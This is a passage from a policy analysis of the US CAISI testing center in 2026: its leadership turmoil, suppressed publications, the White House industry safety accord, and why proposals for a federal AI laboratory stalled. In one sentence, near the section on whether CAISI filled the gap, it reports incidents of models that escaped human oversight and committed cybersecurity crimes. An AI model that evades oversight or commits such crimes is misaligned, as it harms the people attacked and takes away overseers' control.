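The proposals also disagree about independence. CAISI is a government office, and in 2026 the administration replaced its director, stopped most of its publications and brought its staff closer to the White House. A contractor-run laboratory might have resisted some of these changes, because its staff would work for a university or nonprofit. But the government would still pay for the laboratory and choose its work.

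### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, and Transformer reported that hostility toward Anthropic was part of the reason. According to a Washington Post account cited by MeriTalk, the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder explanation from a Commerce official, who said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Its sources said Burns was still onboarding at the time. The episode showed that a new director could lose the job before starting work. Commerce then appointed a qualified replacement, Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term.

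On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its page about the agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the old address showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's website. Transformer found no official explanation. The testing seems to have continued, since Transformer's sources said that CAISI was still working on frontier models.

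Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials gave the instruction to stop publishing in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, described it as a pause while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, the order on classified cyber testing. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to keep some details secret, because a report explaining how a tester got past a safeguard could help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the overall findings. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

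The pause was not complete, because in July CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. A report showing that a Chinese model trailed American ones was unlikely to embarrass the White House, so its publication is little evidence that CAISI could have released a damaging report on an American model.

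Members of both parties objected to the restrictions. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce to justify the leadership changes, the missing page and the blocked reports. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, although studying this was part of its work under the AI Action Plan. The restrictions therefore affected research the administration had requested, as well as tests of American products.

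CAISI also had little influence when the government restricted frontier models, and no official or company was legally required to listen to it. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce cut off access in June. But Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI played a similarly small part when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

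According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a tip from another company apparently prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. If so, officials acted on a competitor's or customer's warning and gave little weight to their own testers.

Fall resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but Axios and MeriTalk described Fall's departure as a resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head.

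The White House then moved closer to running the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A Commerce official said that Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, so the department may have consented to the White House's role from the start.

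In November, the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought the arrangement could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also have helped in June, when the people testing the models were far from the people deciding what to do about them. Critics worried that officials would alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. None of these accounts includes an example of an altered finding. The better-documented problem is that the public could no longer see most of the findings.

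### The Super Intelligence Force and its auditors

While it was restricting CAISI, the White House made a separate arrangement with the companies. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord. The president asked them for "tremendous self-policing," and in October announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into effect. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.)

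Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are its vice chairs. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its power over the companies therefore comes from the president and from whatever authority its members hold in their other jobs.

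The accord originally had no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
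| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The auditor deadline is a voluntary pledge, though it is often described as a demand. It is also easy to meet, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could sign a contract on the last day of December. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

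Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The companies could then end up both writing the standards and paying the auditors. A laboratory could give the auditors tests the companies did not design, but none of the five commitments involves CAISI or any other government tester.

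### Whether a contractor would have been better protected

An FFRDC's staff are not federal employees, its operator has its own board, and its agreement with the government can last up to five years. These features would have helped with some of CAISI's problems more than others.

| What happened to CAISI | How an FFRDC might have been safer | How the government could still have intervened |
|---|---|---|
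| White House removed the director | The operator would normally choose its own director | Commerce could require a say in the choice or put pressure on the operator |
| Commerce removed the page on testing agreements | The laboratory could have its own website | Commerce could control announcements of agreements that it had signed |
| Officials stopped most publications | The agreement could guarantee a right to publish | Commerce could insist on reviewing reports, and officials could classify some findings |
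| Advisers restricted models with little input from CAISI | No clear advantage | Officials could ignore the laboratory's advice too |
| White House asked staff to report to it | The laboratory's staff would still answer to the operator | The White House could direct the CAISI officials who supervised the laboratory |

The director would be the most protected, because a White House official could not directly dismiss a university's employee, and a university that gave in to pressure would have to explain itself to its faculty and trustees. An FFRDC might also keep its researchers more easily, because they could expect to have the same employer after an election.

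It is less clear that a contractor could have kept publishing. The regulation does not guarantee the freedom to publish that the NAIL memo promises, so that freedom would depend on the agreement. Commerce's offices would also approve each project, so an official who expected an embarrassing result could decline to order the test instead of having to suppress a report.

A five-year agreement also does not guarantee five years of funding. Congress appropriates money annually, and in 2026 it set a maximum for CAISI but no minimum. If Congress funded a laboratory in the same way, the Commerce Department could shrink it without ending the agreement. The laboratory's staff might then be at greater risk of losing their jobs than civil servants, who have legal protections against dismissal that a contractor's employees usually lack.

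The operator's board can protect NAIL from political pressure only if the operator can risk displeasing the government. A large university may receive far more federal money for its other research than it would earn from running NAIL. In 2025, the Trump administration froze or canceled research grants to Harvard, Columbia and other universities in disputes that had little to do with the research. A nonprofit that depends mainly on government contracts would be even more vulnerable.

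### How existing centers fared

The Software Engineering Institute is the most encouraging example, because its AI incident team kept taking on new work after the change of president. But the team mostly handles reports of software flaws, which are less likely than tests of an unreleased model to upset a company with connections in the White House.

Los Alamos also let its staff say publicly that companies were ahead of it and that the defense establishment bought technology too slowly. This is modest evidence that contractor staff can criticize their sponsors, although both statements supported the laboratory's case for more money.

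Other centers had less control over their future when the administration's priorities changed. In December 2025, the Energy Department renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, an FFRDC in Colorado, the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The department said the new name reflected a broader view of the laboratory's energy research, which had concentrated on renewable sources. The laboratory had already laid off more than 100 people that May. Its operator could not require the department to keep renewable energy as the priority.

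The same month, White House budget director Russell Vought announced that the National Science Foundation would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which he accused of "climate alarmism." The center is also an FFRDC, run by a nonprofit consortium of universities. Its decades of history, independent operator and strong scientific reputation did not prevent the announcement.

The NAIL memo uses the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as an example of a good relationship with a sponsor. In October 2025, the laboratory announced that it would cut about 550 jobs, or roughly a tenth of its staff. Its managers described this as part of a reorganization. But the White House had proposed cutting NASA's science budget by almost half, and a laboratory with one main customer has to plan for such a cut even if Congress may reject it. NASA might leave "the how" to the laboratory and still determine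 the size of its staff through the budget.

Total research spending by FFRDCs held steady in fiscal 2025, so these cases do not indicate a general collapse. Climate and renewable energy were also unusually clear political targets, whereas the administration wanted more AI research. An AI laboratory would therefore have been more likely to be redirected than closed. A Commerce laboratory could have kept its budget while its evaluators were reassigned to export promotion, much as the Genesis Mission gave the Energy Department's laboratories a different job.

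Congress can partly check the White House by rejecting a proposed budget cut, and it has already written limits on AI work into the law governing the nuclear laboratories. But it can do the same for a government office. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that contractor status protects individual employees and everyday scientific judgment better than it protects a center's mission or budget.

### Too much supervision or too little

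The NAIL memo describes failures at past FFRDCs, including micromanagement, which people complained of at the Energy Department's centers, and mission creep. A sponsor that tries to prevent one of these two problems can easily cause the other.

For an AI laboratory, micromanagement might mean that staff had to wait for an official to approve each change to a test while the model they were testing went on sale. Mission creep might start with a reasonable request, such as helping an agency choose a chatbot, and end with most of the staff working as consultants. NAIL would be unusually prone to mission creep because almost every agency has questions about AI, and the laboratory might need the money agencies would pay for help.

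A narrow mission would also help protect the laboratory from political pressure by limiting the work a sponsor may assign. If the agreement defined the mission as measuring what models can do, the director would have grounds to refuse a request to write promotional material for American exports, which a vague mission to support American leadership in AI would not provide.

Commerce could set priorities once a year and let the laboratory design and run the tests. The agreement could also reserve part of the budget for projects the staff choose. It could require publication within a fixed period unless a named official explained in writing what had to stay secret. The official could still block a report, but would have to take responsibility for it. The memo does not propose these terms, and an administration that wanted control over the findings might not agree to them.

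A law would be harder to change than a contract. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test AI. Commerce could create an FFRDC on its own, but a later secretary could decline to renew the contract. Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from politics. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the center to publish unclassified summaries, which would address two of the worst problems of 2026 without a new laboratory. If Congress did create a laboratory, the CAISI officials in charge of it would need the same kind of rules.

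### Independence from AI companies

A laboratory funded by Congress would have an advantage over the auditors in the September accord, because AI companies would not be paying it. But the organization operating the laboratory might still take money from those companies for other research, or hope to. Commerce would have to examine the finances of the whole organization, not only the unit doing the tests.

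Employees' past jobs are a harder problem. Burns had worked for two of the companies whose models CAISI tests, and many other qualified people have similar histories. A normal conflict-of-interest rule might have kept Burns away from decisions about Anthropic for a year or two. Removing a director because the White House is angry with a former employer makes other researchers worry about which company will fall out of favor next, and it does not make the tests more impartial.

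Companies would also control the laboratory's access to their models. Under the May agreements, developers can give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Safeguards can hide a model's full abilities, because the model may refuse to help with a cyberattack even when it is able to. For the comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI therefore tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off. A developer that disliked the laboratory's last report could offer only the public version next time, and the laboratory might then underestimate the danger.

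A laboratory could test open models more independently than the closed American models at the frontier, because anyone can download an open model's weights and the developer cannot withdraw access after publishing them. Many of the leading Chinese models are open.

Voluntary access also means that a developer could apparently release a model even if the government's testers objected, as the Brennan Center notes. In practice, the developer would have to consider how the administration might respond, especially after the restrictions on Anthropic's models. A laboratory without legal powers might therefore get good access only because companies feared the White House, which would make it harder for the laboratory to stay independent of both.

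## Why no laboratory proposal had been enacted by December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any proposal for a federal AI laboratory or a substitute for one, and no agency appeared to have given notice of a new FFRDC for testing AI. No official seems to have given a public reason for passing over a laboratory, so any explanation has to draw on how far each plan got and what its sponsors and opponents said.

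### How far each proposal got

| Proposal | New laboratory? | Furthest point reached | Parts adopted by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities to train frontier models (Hammond, Brundage, MacAskill) | Yes | Essays and a draft treaty | None known |
| NAIL | Yes | Memo | None known |
| ALRT | No | Recommendation to the president, October 2023 | CAISI took on testing, and the Software Engineering Institute set up an incident team |
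| US-China commission's AGI program | No | Recommendation to Congress, 2024 | None known |
| Department of Energy AI Act | No | Committees in both chambers approved versions in 2024 | The Genesis Mission covers much of the scientific work |
| TEST AI Act | No | The first version left committee in 2024; the second had no action after introduction as of April 2026 | NIST started testbeds of its own |
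| CAISI+ | No | Memo | None, though 2026 bills contain weaker versions of its functions |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No | Introduced; no further action as of June 2026 | Voluntary classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 |
| S. 3952 | No | Introduced, February 2026 | CAISI already does some of the work |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | House committee approved it, June 2026 | CAISI already does some of the work |
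| Great American AI Act | No | Discussion draft, June 2026 | None, though its sponsors turned parts into separate bills |
| ATOMIC Act | No | In a House committee as of July 2026 | None known |
| Liu's plan for defense centers | No | Memo, October 2026 | None known |
| FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI | No | Bills or discussion drafts, December 2026 | Companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors |

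Only the first two rows describe new laboratories, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create either one. The bills that stalled proposed alternatives to a laboratory, but they are useful evidence because a laboratory bill would have faced many of the same committees and budget limits.

AI bills of most kinds moved slowly. The only AI law that Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed as enacted by December 2025 was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent. On September 15, 2026, St. George (2026) wrote in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. The House passed a bill on data center costs the next day, so it could pass a bill related to AI when its leaders gave it priority. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee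 this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

A supporter could have tried to add a laboratory to an annual defense bill instead of relying on a separate bill. Congress put its limits on the nuclear laboratories' AI work into law that way.

### The June 2026 vote on CAISI's budget

The best evidence about money is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee took up on June 25, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the maximum Congress allowed the center for 2026.

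Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said the amount was too little for all the work the bill would give the center. He offered one amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year and another to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could employ, then withdrew both. He said that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, and that the committee would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the floor. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favored a higher figure but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill."

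The record kept by House Science Committee Republicans shows that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, also withdrew an amendment. It would have authorized appropriations and the repayment of loans, probably CAISI's money from the Technology Modernization Fund. The committee adopted other amendments that would give CAISI more work without increasing its budget. They covered standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. The committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to 0.

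Transformer gave a different account of the funding, citing two people familiar with the discussions. They said a procedural rule had stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule prevents a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The ceiling was $20 million, which H.R. 9363 already authorized.

Both parties' records contradict part of this account, because they show that Obernolte did offer the $100 million amendment. The Republican record lists it as withdrawn, and House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists it as "offered and withdrawn." The ceiling could still explain why he withdrew it, and Babin's warning about the bill's future progress would make sense if a larger figure might have kept the bill off the floor. But Obernolte's quoted explanation does not mention a ceiling.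 The evidence that it caused the withdrawal comes from anonymous sources and a plausible reading of Babin's remark.

Transformer's sources might also have had other amendments in mind. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), Lofgren complained that Republicans had barred some Democratic priorities from consideration because otherwise a whole bill might have been thrown out. Her examples were data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI, not CAISI's budget.

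A similar ceiling would have been a serious problem for a laboratory. CAISI+ would need at least $67 million a year, and the comparison figure for full NAIL is $130 million. Even TACK, the prototype, would exceed $20 million at the $30 million a year assumed earlier. A sponsor could have avoided the ceiling by omitting a dollar figure, but the laboratory's funding would then have depended entirely on the appropriations committees.

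A lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because cheaper bills also stalled. The TEST AI Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would authorize no money, and the Department of Energy AI Act failed even after a Senate committee removed its funding. The government also found $5 billion for the Genesis Mission in several agencies' budgets, so CAISI's tight budget was partly a choice about which AI work to fund.

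### Whether CAISI filled the gap

Lawmakers may also have seen no need for a laboratory because CAISI already existed. In a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, House Science Committee Republicans (2026) described it as a hub for technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. On its own, that description could have led members of Congress to think the government already had such a laboratory, although the center operated on about $15 million a year.

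People in both parties still thought the government lacked capacity. Mahmood and two coauthors, who praise President Trump's AI policies, wrote that the government had been "dangerously behind on AI" for years and had lacked the staff, mandate and technical skill to prepare. Babin and Obernolte wanted to give CAISI more money. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, partly because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

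All of these ideas concern CAISI's size, powers or location. Because CAISI already existed, people who wanted more federal testing seem to have had an obvious thing to improve and less reason to design something new. This is an inference from the bills they wrote. No lawmaker appears to have said publicly that CAISI made a laboratory unnecessary.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident might create sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. By September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups that wrote to the Senate could point to several incidents, including models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. These groups were among the most worried about frontier models, but they asked Congress for standards, audits and the preservation of states' power to regulate, not for a laboratory.

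### AI Forge

In June 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, also announced AI Forge, a program that supports safety research without requiring a laboratory. It pays university teams to work on AI problems important to national security. CAISI works closely with both agencies on the program.

AI Forge covers interpretability, control and robustness against attack, the same three subjects the NAIL memo took from the AI Action Plan. NSF gives a rationale similar to Hammond's, that companies neglect many problems that matter for national security because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. Company representatives and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence bodies agreed on 15 research challenges, which the program will revise every six months.

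GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains the selection process:

1. A university submits one five-page proposal addressing one of the challenges.
2. The program's governing council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day."
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research, which administers the program, negotiates a contract with each university.
4. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

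The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overhead but not computing. Teams list their estimated need for cloud computing or access to frontier models separately. They should normally release their results under a license that lets others use them freely. TACK's assumed annual budget of $30 million would pay for 20 projects at the cap.

Universities were interested. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. But the program's website listed no active projects or published results in August 2026, so it was too early to judge the research.

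The rules exclude national laboratories and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), even as subcontractors. Carnegie Mellon can take part, but the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC it runs, cannot. The existing centers that some proposals would rely on for AI safety work therefore cannot receive this funding.

AI Forge could do some of NAIL's long-term research, and might do it sooner. It would be a poor substitute for the rest of NAIL's work, because a professor with a one-year award cannot keep a team ready to test a new foreign model or maintain a secure site for unreleased weights. Most of the listed government sponsors are military or intelligence bodies, which may have little interest in testing how a model performs in a hospital or a bank. The program began only in June 2026, so it cannot explain why nobody acted on the laboratory proposals before then, although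 it may reduce interest in them later.

### From safety to competitiveness and security

In 2023, safety was the usual reason for proposing a larger federal role. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI then openly favored licensing powerful models and that governments were meeting for an AI safety summit. Hammond's essay called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and the committee that proposed ALRT wanted institutions to support "safer AI systems." The Biden administration included "safety" in the name of its new testing center.

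The Trump administration changed the stated purpose of federal AI policy in 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the previous administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and says the president eliminated them immediately upon returning to office. The AI Action Plan emphasized American leadership instead. Commerce removed "Safety" from CAISI's name in June 2025, and NIST removed it from the name of its research consortium in May 2026. H.R. 9363 would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, Babin presented that bill and nine others as a step toward securing American leadership.

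NAIL's proposers adapted to this. The Federation of American Scientists titled its memo as an offer to support the administration's AI agenda, and none of NAIL's four missions mentions safety. The plan still went no further than Hammond's. It is therefore hard to blame the failure mainly on hostility to AI safety, which should have been less of an obstacle to a laboratory for standards, exports and security.

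The administration supported AI work at the national laboratories. CSIS traces the push for the Energy Department's laboratories to work with frontier AI companies to the Action Plan and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large tax and spending law of 2025. Congress and the president therefore legislated on AI at the laboratories, but they did so to speed up scientific research. A proposal for a testing laboratory had to compete with a use of AI that promised new materials and medicines and was unlikely to produce unfavorable findings about American products.

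Concern about dangerous models returned after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Executive Order 14409 followed in June, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it also ties security to protecting intellectual property and keeping America's lead in AI. The order relied on existing agencies and funding, so the renewed concern didn't lead to a new institution.

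In September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This preference did not rule out a laboratory, which would not regulate anyone, but officials who expected companies to hire their own auditors probably felt less need to pay for a public testing center.

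### The dispute over state laws

CAISI's best chance of a much larger budget was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would authorize $100 million a year. The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years, and disagreement over that provision stopped the entire bill.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use them. Representative Lori Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, as well as part of another on watermarks. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by replacing them with national rules that state attorneys general could enforce.

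Supporters of the clause could argue that one national system would be easier to run than several state systems, particularly for audits that need scarce experts. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the clause a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from going further than Congress as new harms emerged. His group had already started advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, against such a clause. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

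The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Transformer reported that most Democrats considered the override too broad and that it had "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress. This is one of the better-documented causes, because the opponents gave their reasons publicly and the sponsors never introduced the full draft.

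The sponsors instead moved parts of it separately. Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a legal basis but only $20 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, which covers the rules for developers, followed on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The dispute over state laws stalled the $100 million in the large bill, and the money stayed out of the small one because Obernolte withdrew his amendment.

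Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. This should make the bills easier for Democrats to support but could reduce Republican support. The president had signed an order in December 2025 aimed at differing state rules. By December 2026, Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

The dispute about overriding state laws does not directly explain what happened to NAIL. A bill that only created a laboratory would not need to override those laws, so its sponsor could have avoided the argument.

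### Why Commerce did not start one itself

Commerce could have set up NAIL without waiting for Congress, under the ordinary procurement rules, as its agency NIST had done with the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. The department has never publicly explained why it didn't, and there is no public evidence that it formally considered doing so.

Lack of money is the most likely reason, since Commerce would have had to promise steady support while Congress was giving CAISI no more than $10 million a year. Turmoil at CAISI probably mattered as well. Its staff would have been the natural choice to write the case for a laboratory and then supervise it, but CAISI had three different heads between April and July 2026, and White House officials became increasingly involved in its work. This would have made it difficult to plan a new institution, though no official has cited it as a reason.

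The Federation of American Scientists expected the process to take 18 months. If Commerce had published a notice in July 2025, as soon as the AI Action Plan appeared, the laboratory would have opened in about January 2027, so nobody should have expected a working NAIL by December 2026. But the 18 months do not explain why Commerce had not published even the first notice by then. The wait might have discouraged officials who wanted results quickly, but they could have started in 2025 and still opened the laboratory well before the end of the president's term.

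### Sponsors and committees

NAIL had no congressional sponsor, though it is harder to document how much this mattered. Obernolte sponsored H.R. 9363, negotiated over its budget and could return to it later. A sponsor for NAIL could have asked Commerce to study the idea, requested a small appropriation for TACK or tried to add it to a larger bill. The Department of Homeland Security's first FFRDC had such support in Congress, which authorized it in the law that created the department.

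The Department of Energy AI Act did not become law, even though its sponsor, Joe Manchin, chaired the Senate committee that approved it. NAIL had no sponsor, which explains why Congress never debated it, but a sponsor might not have been enough to get it enacted.

Divided committee responsibility could have been an obstacle in the Senate. The Commerce Committee handled the bills to put CAISI into law, while the Energy and Natural Resources Committee handled Manchin's bill. A proposal for NIST and the Energy Department to share a laboratory might have needed support from both. This was less of a problem in the House, where the Science Committee took up bills on both NIST and the Energy Department. The committee approved H.R. 9363 with no opposing votes, but as of mid-November, AIP listed no further action on it.

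Lofgren had hoped the House would vote on the June bills before that Congress ended in early January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.
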